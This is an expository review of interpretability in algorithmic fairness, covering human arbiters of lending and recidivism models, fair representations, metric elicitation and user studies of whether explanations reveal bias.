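# Interpretability in algorithmic fairness: rejecting unfair models and making fair representations readable

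## Two uses of interpretability in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether decisions based on statistical models, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, disadvantage people because of their race, gender or a similar characteristic. Interpretability is the effort to make models, or the data that go into them, understandable to people. Fairness researchers have wanted interpretability for two reasons, which Wang, Buçinca and Ma (2024) contrast in *Learning Interpretable Fair Representations*. They write that earlier work sought it for "allowing a human to discard unfair models", and they cite *Abstracting Fairness*, by Dwork, Ilvento and colleagues (2020), as an example. Wang and colleagues instead want people to be able to read data that an algorithm has already altered to hide race or gender. Readable data would guard against the bias of a person who decides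 with a model's help, and would let recipients explore the data for other purposes.

The earlier use is easiest to see in home lending. Suppose a lender submits a classifier, meaning a rule that gives each applicant a yes or a no, together with a causal model, a diagram of which facts about an applicant influence which others. The pair passes a technical test of fairness. But the lender has contrived the diagram so that zip code does the work of race. Dwork and colleagues imagine a domain expert who looks at the pair and rejects it anyway, and they describe interpretability as whatever lets such a "human arbiter" do this. (They also prove that one could extract from the arbiter's verdicts a rough measure of which people are alike.)

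Wang and colleagues consider a different person, the loan officer who reviews a single application alongside the model's prediction. The prediction may be fair, but the officer also sees the original application and may reintroduce bias. They also have a commercial concern. A company that buys unreadable data can do little with it beyond the prediction task it contracted for, but if it could read the data, it might notice correlations that help it refine its products.

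The two human roles are the arbiter, who accepts or rejects a whole model and need not meet any applicants, and the decision-maker, who rules on individuals one at a time. Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, and Wang and colleagues call the decision-maker the "final arbiter", but the roles differ enough to need separate terms.

A lender can use a predictive model in three ways. It can let the model's output stand as the decision, in which case no one is there to use an interpretation. It can ask an arbiter to approve the model and then let its outputs stand. Or it can give the prediction to an officer who makes the final decision, which is known as assisted decision-making. A lender can have both an arbiter and an officer, but the two need to see different things. The arbiter has to be able to notice when zip code is standing in for race, while the officer's copy of the file should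 have that information removed. An arbiter should check that the removal worked, and couldn't do so from the officer's copy alone.

### What counts as unfair

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which decisions should not improperly depend. These attributes are often listed in law. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (Baumann and Rumberger, 2018) gives the German list, which includes ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. A proxy is an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Zip code is the standard American example. Deleting the race column from a dataset achieves little because a model can often reconstruct race from proxies in the remaining columns.

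Whether a classifier is unfair depends on what one measures. Take a lender with 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 50 | 30 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 18 |
| Approved, would not repay | 10 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 25% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 80% | 60% |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive outcomes across groups:

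P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The lender approves 50 people in group A and 25 in group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. Equality of opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a replacement, compares only the people who merit the positive outcome:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

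Here the rates are 40 out of 50 and 18 out of 30, so the gap is 20 points. (A real lender would have trouble filling in the second row of the table, since nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.)

The gaps are close in size here, but they can differ widely. If the lender approves 25 more people from group B, all of whom will default, both groups have an approval rate of 50% and demographic parity holds, but creditworthy applicants from group B are no better off. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 50 and the 30 who would repay. The opportunity gap would then be zero, but the approval gap would still be 20 points, so the lender would violate demographic parity without making any mistakes. Hardt and colleagues raise both objections to demographic parity. The counterargument is that a criterion based on who "would repay" takes the difference between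 50 and 30 as given. Baumann and Rumberger make this point about the political idea of formal equality of opportunity, arguing that long-standing structural inequality can leave people with worse records on the relevant measures, however able or motivated they are.

Both criteria are averages, and averages can hide a good deal. The lender could choose its 18 creditworthy borrowers in group B by the first letter of their surnames without moving either gap. Individual fairness rules this out. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it by means of a metric d, which assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 according to how much they differ for the task at hand. If M(x) is the distribution over outcomes that person x faces, the requirement is

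D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two distributions. For a yes-or-no loan this is just the difference in the chance of approval, so two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in that chance by at most ten points. Two applicants with identical finances, at distance zero, must have the same chance, and surnames do not come into it. The difficulty is obvious enough: someone has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, perhaps under a regulator, and they admitted that justifying access to one was among the hardest parts of their proposal.

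The best case for an arbiter is that they can bring knowledge that is absent from the statistics. An outsider can calculate both group gaps from the table without seeing the model. Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" because they use only the outcomes, the decisions (or the scores behind them) and the group labels, and they count this as a practical advantage when the model is a trade secret. But they also prove that oblivious tests can't distinguish between two quite different scenarios. In one, a score adds the applicant's group, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, to the applicant's financial record. In the other, the score is simply the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and on which repayment really does depend. Only the first looks like profiling, but Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that repayment, group and score have exactly the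 same joint distribution in both, so every oblivious test must give the same result. Even the full list of features is little help until somebody says what the features mean or what causes what.

### Fair representations

A fair representation, Z, is a transformed version of the data that keeps information useful for predicting an outcome, Y, but is statistically independent of the protected attribute, S. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, state the aim as minimising I(Z; S) while keeping I(Z; Y) above some floor. Here I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when knowing one variable tells you nothing about the other. If Z really is independent of S, any rule that uses Z alone will approve both groups at the same rate, whatever its author intended. A trusted party can therefore hold the sensitive data and release only Z, without supervising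 what others build with it. Independence guarantees demographic parity but does not by itself guarantee equality of opportunity.

The approach goes back to *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013), which replaces each person with a list of probabilities, one for each of a set of prototypes. An applicant might be 70% prototype 3 and 30% prototype 8. Training adjusts the prototypes to reduce three penalties at once: one for differences between groups in how often their members are assigned to each prototype, one for failing to reconstruct the original data, and one for wrong predictions. The prototypes are points in the same space as the applicants, so each has its own income, age and debts, and one could in principle read it as a profile. This made the first learned fair representation less opaque than most of its successors.

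Those successors mostly use neural networks, and many train the networks against each other. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015), one network, the encoder, turns X into Z, and a second, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from Z. Training alternates between improving the adversary's predictions and changing the encoder to make them worse. Other terms in the objective reward the encoder for keeping Z useful for prediction and, if wanted, for reconstructing X. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) proved in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* that the best possible adversary's score limits how large the demographic parity gap can be for any yes-or-no classifier that uses Z. Wang and colleagues later built on their system.

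The adversary in a real training run is not the best possible one, so a representation that defeats it may still contain the protected attribute. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, using automated model search to try to recover the attribute from the finished representations, in about 110,000 runs. Where a method involved randomness or rounded the representation to a few values, recovery fell towards chance as the weight on fairness rose. Four deterministic methods, including an adversarial one and the 2013 prototype method, kept leaking the attribute at many or all settings. Part of the explanation is that a network loses no information if every layer sends different inputs to different outputs. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the adversarial method even produced fair decisions from a representation that still contained the attribute. Fair decisions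 are therefore poor evidence that the attribute has been removed, and anyone who plans to pass the data on to a company or a loan officer needs it to be removed.

The usual method produces a latent embedding, a row of numbers such as 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, with no stated meaning. No single entry is the applicant's income, but income may have left traces in all of them, mixed with everything else, because the encoder is trained to help prediction and hide the sensitive attribute, not to keep columns recognisable. A loan officer can do nothing with such a row, and the arbiter is not much better off. In *SoK*, a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) point out that methods which clean the data before training usually damage the original meaning of the features, and that even a very simple model is hard to understand if its inputs are not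 understandable. Edwards and Storkey had already remarked in 2015 that in some regulated areas one might want the transformation to preserve the meaning of the data as well as remove the sensitive part. A readable fair representation, such as an altered photograph or table of applicants, is an attempt to do both.

### What "interpretable" means

The field has no settled answer on what makes a model or a dataset interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and concluded that the term "holds no agreed upon meaning". Some authors meant that a person could work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time. Others meant that each input and each parameter has an intuitive explanation, a standard that even a two-line formula fails if its inputs come from a latent embedding. Still others meant an explanation supplied after the fact, which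 may be plausible without describing how the model works. Their reasons for wanting interpretability varied just as much, and fairness was only one of them. Lipton advised that any claim about interpretability should specify a definition.

A practical definition of interpretability fits both uses in fairness research. A model or dataset is interpretable, for a specific person and task, to the extent that the person can do the task with the information they have. An arbiter's task is to reject unfair models and accept fair ones. A decision-maker's task is to judge individual cases well without reintroducing group bias, and a company exploring the data needs to find real patterns. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) support this idea in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, where they argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by how far it enables concrete decisions and interventions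 outside interpretability research.

This standard is demanding because it requires measuring interpretability by watching people work. A short list of rules may look clear, yet an arbiter may be unable to spot the unfair one. An altered photograph may be easy to recognise but have no effect on the decisions of the officer who looks at it. Wang and colleagues judged the readability of their own images by eye and left tests with human subjects for later.

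## What follows if a person can tell fair models from unfair ones

Suppose a knowledgeable person can look at a lending model and reliably tell whether it is fair, as supporters of interpretability hope. In *Abstracting Fairness*, Dwork and colleagues study what can be learned from such a person's verdicts, leaving aside how the person reaches them. They find that enough verdicts can be used to reconstruct a rough version of the metric that individual fairness requires.

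The person need not be able to explain their judgments. Dwork and colleagues model the arbiter as an oracle, theoretical computer science's term for a black box that answers one type of question. A committee or a benchmark test could equally be the arbiter. The oracle receives a classifier and its context, and accepts or rejects them as a pair.

### Why the arbiter needs the context

The context in their main example is a causal model, and the fairness test is counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Formally, the requirement is

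P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, X is the person's other features, Ŷ is the prediction and U stands for background factors that nobody has observed. The subscript A←a′ means that one sets the attribute to a′ and lets the consequences work their way through the causal model.

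Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate the calculation with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, measured from 0 to 1. Their causal model sets income at 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a personal term that covers everything else. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his personal term is 0.2. If he were an immigrant with the same personal term, his income would be 0.7. If the authority investigates everyone with an income below 0.8, its rule is unfair, because it does not investigate Bob but would if he were an immigrant.

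If the model has no arrow from nationality to income, the verdict changes. Bob then earns 0.9 whatever his nationality, so the same rule passes. Kusner and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier is counterfactually fair if it uses only features that, according to the model, the protected attribute does not influence directly or indirectly. An honest modeller can use this result to build a fair classifier, but a dishonest one can use it to get an unfair classifier approved. The lender who uses zip code as a proxy for race need only submit a diagram in which race has no influence on where people live and a common cause explains the correlation. Kusner and colleagues partly prevent this by arguing that the causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race, should normally count as protected too. The data can't always show that the diagram is wrong, as the two scenarios from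 Hardt and colleagues showed.

Inspecting the classifier without the diagram doesn't help either. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer whose aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so a price based on colour alone overcharges them. In a linear version of the model, a price based on both colour and race is fair, because including race corrects for its effect on car colour. An arbiter who only checked whether race was among the inputs would get both cases wrong.

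Honest modellers face a milder version of the problem, since they rarely know the right diagram. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 possible diagrams. Valério and colleagues therefore ran audits over many plausible diagrams and measured how many decisions flipped when they changed the protected attribute. On simulated data, the average share of flipped decisions rose as they added constraints on which variables could come first, and fell when they forbade a direct arrow from the attribute to one of the features, so an auditor's assumptions could support or undermine a finding of bias. On COMPAS and a census dataset, though, they detected well-known biases with high confidence from very few assumptions, so the choice of diagram does not always determine the result.

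### Strong and weak oracles

A strong oracle is an arbiter who makes no mistakes by their own standard. Dwork and colleagues define it by the pairs of contexts and classifiers it accepts, and write T for the set of classifiers it accepts in at least one context. T can have many members, since there may be several fair ways to lend.

A weak oracle accepts everything that the strong oracle accepts and rejects any classifier that is further than some tolerance δ from every member of T. Its answers on all other classifiers can be arbitrary. This is closer to a real expert, who might recognise a fair model and a very unfair one but be inconsistent about one that is nearly fair.

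The definition depends on what "further" means, and Dwork and colleagues consider two measures. Hamming distance is the number of people who get a different decision. Transportation cost is the share of pairs of people whom the fair classifier treats alike but the candidate treats differently.

Suppose a fair classifier t approves two applicants, Ann and Ben, and refuses two others, Cal and Dee. If 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, t = (1,1,0,0). The four applicants form six pairs, and t gives both people the same decision in two of them, Ann with Ben and Cal with Dee.

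| Candidate | Decisions | Hamming distance from t | Cost from t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Ben as well | (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1/6 |
| Swaps Ben and Cal | (1,0,1,0) | 2 | 2/6 |
| Reverses every decision | (0,0,1,1) | 4 | 0 |
| Approves everyone | (1,1,1,1) | 2 | 0 |

The classifier c = (1,0,0,0) separates Ann from Ben and leaves Cal with Dee, so moving from t to c breaks one pair out of six. Moving from c to t breaks two of the six, because c treats Ben, Cal and Dee alike, while t separates Ben from both Cal and Dee.

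The complement of t reverses every decision, refusing loans to the two people who should have them and approving the two who should not. It is as far from t as possible in Hamming distance, but its transportation cost is zero because it keeps each pair together. An oracle that judges by transportation cost may know which people should get the same decision without knowing who should get a loan. Its verdicts can therefore reveal the grouping {Ann, Ben} and {Cal, Dee}, but not which group to approve.

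### Recovering the fair classifiers

With a strong oracle, recovering T is simple in principle. Theorem 3.1 of *Abstracting Fairness* covers any definition of fairness whose possible contexts can all be listed in a time that depends only on the number of possible individuals. Causal diagrams of limited size meet this condition. The procedure goes through every classifier in every context, submits each pair that passes the formal definition to the oracle, and records the classifiers the oracle accepts. These are exactly the classifiers in T, regardless of the oracle's reasons or the structure of T.

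The drawback is the number of questions. Four applicants allow 16 possible classifiers, while a lender with 200 applicants has 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, before counting the contexts. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the inefficiency and present the theorem as a conceptual result.

Exhaustive search also works with a weak oracle based on Hamming distance if any two members of T are more than 4δ apart. The accepted classifiers then form separate clusters, one around each member of T.

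Transportation cost makes recovery harder. The lopsided classifier (1,0,0,0) is at a transportation cost of only 1/6 from both (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0), which group people quite differently. If the oracle accepts it, one can't tell which fair classifier it resembles. Classifiers that approve everyone or no one are even worse, because they are at zero transportation cost from every classifier.

The extraction procedure in Theorem 3.2 deals with this as follows.

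1. List every classifier that the weak oracle accepts in some context, again by brute force.
2. Discard the lopsided ones, meaning those that put a share of √(2δ) or less of the population on one side.
3. Compare the remaining classifiers two at a time. If each side of one falls almost entirely on a single side of the other, both approximate the same fair classifier. Sort them into clusters on this basis, keeping apart those that point in opposite directions.
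4. Within a cluster, discard any classifier that produces something outside the cluster when one merges it with another member. Merging here means approving everyone whom either of them approves.
5. Merge all the survivors. The fair classifier t is always among them, so anyone whom the merged classifier still refuses must be someone whom t refuses. A mirror-image merger, which refuses everyone whom any survivor refuses, picks out people whom t approves.

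For a cluster around the complement of t, the same steps give the two groups with their labels reversed. The procedure leaves a few people unplaced, and the theorem limits how many. If t divides 1,000 people evenly and the oracle tolerates 1% of pairs, the procedure misses at most about ten people from each group and places everyone else in the right group.

Theorem 3.2 requires more of T than Theorem 3.1 does. Every fair classifier other than "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" must be well balanced. At a tolerance of 1% of pairs, the approved and refused groups must each contain more than 28% of the population, which rules out a lender who ought to approve one applicant in five. Any two fair classifiers must also differ substantially, unless one is the complement of the other. Of the four possible combinations of their decisions, at most one can be empty, and each of the others must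 cover more than 28% of the population. Two fair lenders who disagree only about a few borderline cases would violate this condition, so one of them would have to count as an approximation of the other. Dwork and colleagues do not know whether they can relax the condition. Their last assumption, which they describe as mild, is that if the oracle rejects the complement of a fair classifier, it also rejects everything very close to that complement.

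### What the result implies about interpretability

If interpretability lets a knowledgeable person separate truly fair classifiers from truly unfair ones, then there is a procedure for extracting a metric, or measure of who is similar to whom, from that person. Dwork and colleagues regard this as evidence for a conjecture that "a metric is always at the heart of fairness". People who prefer an arbiter's judgement because they distrust similarity metrics would then still be relying on one.

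Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that for many tasks no similarity metric is possible, because the moral values at stake have no common scale. If so, either nobody can reliably recognise a fair model for those tasks, or what the procedure extracts is not a similarity metric in the relevant sense.

Each accepted classifier produces a measure with only two values: people who get the same decision are at distance 0, and everyone else is at distance 1. If a fair lender approves applicants with a credit score of 620 or more, then applicants with scores of 619 and 620 are at distance 1, while applicants with scores of 620 and 850 are at distance 0. This measure only restates the lender's decisions, but the metric in individual fairness was supposed to constrain them. If the oracle also accepts (1,0,1,0), Ann and Ben are at distance 0 on one measure and distance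 1 on the other. Dwork and colleagues suggest that questioning several oracles with different tolerances for unfairness and combining the results could give a finer measure, but this would multiply the number of questions, which was already impossibly large.

The theorems also assume that the arbiter gives the same verdict whenever they see the same pair. The proof doesn't show that any actual person can do this, or that their verdicts track fairness. Experiments on whether people recognise an unfair model have to settle that. Dwork and colleagues note that the procedure also works with an imperfect arbiter, including one who accepts some unfair classifiers, and that better arbiters yield better metrics. An arbiter who sees nothing wrong with using zip code in place of race will produce a metric that treats residents of the two neighbourhoods as different.

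### Asking about people instead of models

Most attempts to learn a usable metric have relied on judgements about a few people at a time, which keeps the number of questions manageable. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposed two types of question for a "human fairness arbiter". The easy type asks whether person a is more like b or more like c. The hard type asks for the distance between a and b as a number.

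Ilvento's method picks one person, r, as a reference point and uses easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from r. A few hard questions then attach numbers to the ordering. For any two people x and y, the method estimates their distance as

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|

This estimate never exceeds the true distance by more than a small rounding error. Individual fairness uses the distance between two people to limit how differently they may be treated, so an underestimate makes the rule stricter and does not harm fairness. But two people at the same distance from r look identical even if they are very different, so Ilvento adds more reference points to tell them apart. For N people and a rounding error of α, each reference point requires on the order of N log N easy questions and max(1/α, log N) hard ones. With 200 applicants, that is roughly 1,500 easy questions per reference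 point, which a patient person could answer.

Ilvento's method still assumes a single arbiter, or several who agree about everything. The arbiter must have no explicit biases, know the field well enough, hold stable opinions and answer consistently. A relaxed version allows limited numerical errors and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to judge.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, went further in allowing for mistakes. One of them, Pragya Sur, is also an author of *Abstracting Fairness*. They use only the easy questions and assume that an expert is more likely to answer correctly when the difference is large:

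P(i is closer to k than to j) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

They also assume that d is a Mahalanobis distance, which gives different weights to features and combinations of features, and they prove that their algorithm's estimate approaches the true weights as the number of people grows. In their tests, classifiers that they trained to be fair by the estimated metric scored within 1% of the same fairness level on the true metric. But a computer supplied all the answers, using metrics that the researchers had generated at random, even where the data described real people. In the simulations with 120 people, the algorithm used answers to about half of all possible questions, or some 840,000. An expert who took ten seconds per answer would need more than 2,300 hours.

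### What happened with real people

The studies with human participants are small, and most use the COMPAS data, which covers defendants from Broward County, Florida. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) kept the answers of 20 Americans who had served on juries. Each rated how likely each of 200 defendants was to commit another crime within two years. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar and fitted several metrics to 140 of the defendants. On the other 60, the fitted metrics were clearly better than simple baselines at predicting which of two defendants was more similar to a third, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings.

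This probably wasn't a fairness metric. The former jurors estimated the risk of reoffending, and nobody asked them which defendants deserved the same treatment. Two defendants can seem equally dangerous for reasons that a court should ignore. The participants also disagreed about how risk should affect bail. One would have granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, and another would have granted it to none.

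Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked people directly about treatment instead of fitting a metric. They showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each and asked whether the two should get the same prediction. The answers became 1,432 constraints, which could contradict each other, and an algorithm looked for the most accurate model that respected them. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy varied widely from student to student. Some sets of constraints allowed large gains in fairness for a slight loss of accuracy. For others, the algorithm could do no better than mix the most accurate model with random guessing. The number of constraints explained only part of this variation, since error rates differed by nearly eight percentage points even among students whose answers produced about 16. When Jung and colleagues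 pooled the constraints from all 43 students, they could keep the most accurate model if they allowed an average violation of roughly 25%. They cautioned that the students were not people whom COMPAS affects, and that the results shouldn't guide policy on it.

A narrower question is which features a similarity measure should include. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) studied this by showing crowdworkers pairs of people whom a candidate measure rated as highly similar but who received different predictions from a recidivism tool. People should find the difference unfair if the measure is good; if they find it fair, the measure has probably left out a relevant feature or included an irrelevant one. From the crowdworkers' judgments, the study concluded that a measure for American recidivism tools should include age and sex but not race. The result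 is modest, but an arbiter would need to know this kind of fact when examining a model.

The most recent study, *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), separates two judgements that the others combine, namely who is similar and how differently a model may treat similar people. Shah had ten annotators judge similarity in 500 pairs of Black defendants and ten in 500 pairs of white defendants, with race omitted from the profiles. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. Shah then fitted a metric to the majority's answers for each population and asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants. Their 12,000 answers gave typical limits of about 0.04 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the data did not firmly establish a difference between the panels.

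When Shah trained a model with the respondents' limits instead of a looser limit of 0.10, the rate of violations fell from 22% to 3%, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.2%. However, some of the features that described defendants in the training data differed from those the annotators had seen, so the annotators had never endorsed the metric in the form that the model used.

Shah also reports a much easier way to comply, which is to pull every risk score nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5. This eliminated the violations and made the scores much less informative, but it didn't change a single yes-or-no decision, since every score stayed on the same side of 0.5. And because the annotators compared defendants only within each population, a model could give every member of one group a score of 0 and every member of the other a score of 1 without breaking any of the rules. Any arbiter would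 reject that model. So even if people's judgments of similarity are sound, a measure based on them can permit blatant discrimination if nobody asked them about the right pairs.

Disagreement between annotators is a different problem. Taking a majority vote or an average makes sense if people are imperfect observers of a single truth, as the oracle model assumes. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) disputes that there is a single truth, on the grounds that similarity between people is an "essentially contested construct" with several reasonable interpretations that depend on context. If so, Jung's 43 students may not have been making errors, and collecting more answers would measure their disagreement more precisely without resolving it. Fleisher adds that metrics learned from people may encode their implicit biases. Ilvento requires the arbiter to be free of explicit bias, but this does not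 exclude implicit bias.

In all four studies with real people, participants made judgements about defendants, and none had to accept or reject a whole model. People who can say that two defendants deserve the same treatment may still not notice that a model with hundreds of features treats them differently, or understand why.

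## Can people recognise an unfair model from an explanation?

The usual way to help an arbiter notice such things is to provide an explanation, an account of which features drive a model's outputs. Many people hope that explanations will expose unfairness. *Beyond XAI* (2023), citing an earlier survey, notes that of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability, 26 also discuss fairness. However, Schöffer (2023), in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, reviewed the benefits that researchers expect from transparency, such as easier fairness audits, and found that many lacked theoretical or empirical support.

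The argument for relying on an arbiter has four premises:

1. **Faithfulness.** The explanation describes how the model actually works.
2. **Visibility.** If the model is unfair, the unfairness shows in the explanation.
3. **Recognition.** The person who reads the explanation can tell that the model is unfair, and doesn't mistake fair models for unfair ones.
4. **Authority.** That person has the power to reject the model, and has something else to use in its place.

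All four conditions have to hold. An explanation might correctly list zip code as the most important feature in a lending model, but that doesn't help a reader recognise unfairness if they don't know which groups live in which zip codes.

### Faithfulness

An explanation can look fair when the model is not. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) warned that existing tools could easily make unfair models seem acceptable. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) holds that after-the-fact explanations made without access to a model's internals cannot reliably certify its fairness. The reasons language models give for their own answers raise a similar worry. One remedy is to use a model simple enough to read directly, although this may have drawbacks.

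Two of the main experiments with human participants used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers could therefore take an explanation straight from the formula. When participants missed something, a misleading explanation was usually not the reason.

### When race is in plain view

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 American crowdworkers to judge software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Half saw a model trained on the COMPAS data, in which being African-American raised the predicted risk. The other half saw a model trained on an adjusted version of the data, in which race had almost no effect. Each participant read one of four styles of explanation. For a young African-American defendant called Iliana, whom the first model expected to reoffend, they looked roughly like this:

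| Style | What the participant learned | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Being African-American adds one plus sign to the risk, and being under 30 adds four | Whole model |
| Demographic | 40% of white and 55% of African-American defendants in the data reoffended | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | The prediction would have been different if Iliana had been white | One case |
| Case-based | Of ten people in the data with the same profile, six reoffended | One case |

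Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale. Changing the defendant's race would have reversed two of these predictions. This allowed Dodge and colleagues to study both unfairness in the model as a whole and unfairness to particular defendants.

People noticed both differences to some extent. Those who saw the original model gave lower fairness ratings than those who saw the adjusted one (p = 0.03). The difference between cases was much clearer, with participants rating predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others (p < 0.001). The styles that explained a single case brought out this second difference better, and the sensitivity style did so significantly better than the input-influence style. This makes sense because readers of the sensitivity style can see directly that race changed the result, whereas readers of the input-influence style have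 to work out that Iliana was close enough to the threshold for a single plus sign to matter.

This is the most encouraging result for the arbiter, but it depends on which cases people see. Dodge and colleagues found only 23 race-dependent predictions among roughly 1,000 test cases, and deliberately showed each participant two of them. Someone who picked six cases at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one. An arbiter with case-by-case explanations would therefore need a way to find the cases that reveal unfairness.

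The ratings also depended on what participants already believed, so the same explanation could count for or against a model. About a third thought using race to predict crime was fair or had no strong view, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the adjusted one. Participants who trusted machine learning in general became more confident in the model's fairness when they read a whole-model explanation.

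Another difficulty is that participants may simply have objected to the mention of race, rather than recognised that the model was unfair. The car insurance example from Kusner and colleagues showed that whether a model mentions race is an unreliable test of unfairness.

### When the bias runs through a proxy

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether people also notice bias when the protected attribute is absent. Their 350 American participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model that the researchers had biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, and the model counted attending a women's college against the applicant. The loan profiles came from a real lending website, but the researchers added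 the genders and universities to control the correlation between them.

About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart of how far each feature pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The chart was accurate, and its bar for a women's college pointed towards "late". All participants judged ten applicants before learning anything about bias. Adding the chart had the following effects, where "approval" means predicting that the applicant will pay on time.

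| Effect of the chart | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Approval rate for women | −13 points | −7 points |
| Approval rate for men | −4 points (not significant) | No change |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

In the top row, as one would expect, people concluded that the model was unfair when a bar was labelled "gender", but not when it was labelled with the name of a college. Some who saw the college name took the chart as information about the college, and wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good one. The explanation included the proxy for gender, but people did not recognise it as one.

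More surprisingly, the other rows show that the chart made decisions less fair in both groups, including the group that had noticed the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise an unfair prediction. They cite an earlier experiment on rental housing by Wang, Liang and Yin, in which explanations also made decisions less fair. This matters less for an arbiter than for a loan officer, but it means we can't infer good decisions from a correct verdict, or the reverse. Green and Chen likewise found that perceived and actual fairness were unrelated.

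Before a second round of ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told all participants that the model had failed a common legal test, which requires the disadvantaged group's approval rate to be at least 80% of the other group's. Some participants in the university condition also learned which colleges were associated with women. Among people who had the chart, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66, raised women's approval rate by ten points, and raised the ratio of women's to men's approval rates by 0.16. People without the chart also became more critical of the model after learning both facts, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer.

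Participants who had the chart but received only a general warning about proxies, with zip code and race as the example, also improved. Their fairness rating fell by 0.43 and the ratio rose by 0.10. A suspicious reader with an accurate chart seems to do better than an unsuspecting one. This favours the arbiter, whose job is to look for discrimination, which nobody had asked participants to do in the first round. But these participants already knew that the model was biased, and an arbiter has to find that out.

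The disclosures also mostly offset harm that the chart had done. Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in the fairness of decisions between people who had neither a chart nor a disclosure and people who had both. Some participants trusted the model regardless. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### A chart of the bias itself

If people miss proxies in a chart of features, one could show them a chart of the bias instead. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such a chart with 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, who decided whether to grant parole. A vertical line showed how biased the AI was and against which group, and horizontal bars showed how much each feature contributed. A short video taught participants how to read the chart.

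People correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and which group the AI disadvantaged 60% of the time. Daish and colleagues describe this as a high degree of understanding. It would be poor for an arbiter, because people made these errors even though the chart displayed the answer.

The headline finding, that the charts made people's own decisions fairer, may only reflect the number of decisions participants made in each condition. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and on white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without any AI, 16.7 with AI recommendations and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy, would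 show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported improvement is therefore about what one would expect if the charts did nothing. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run beforehand that the unequal numbers would not distort their results, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

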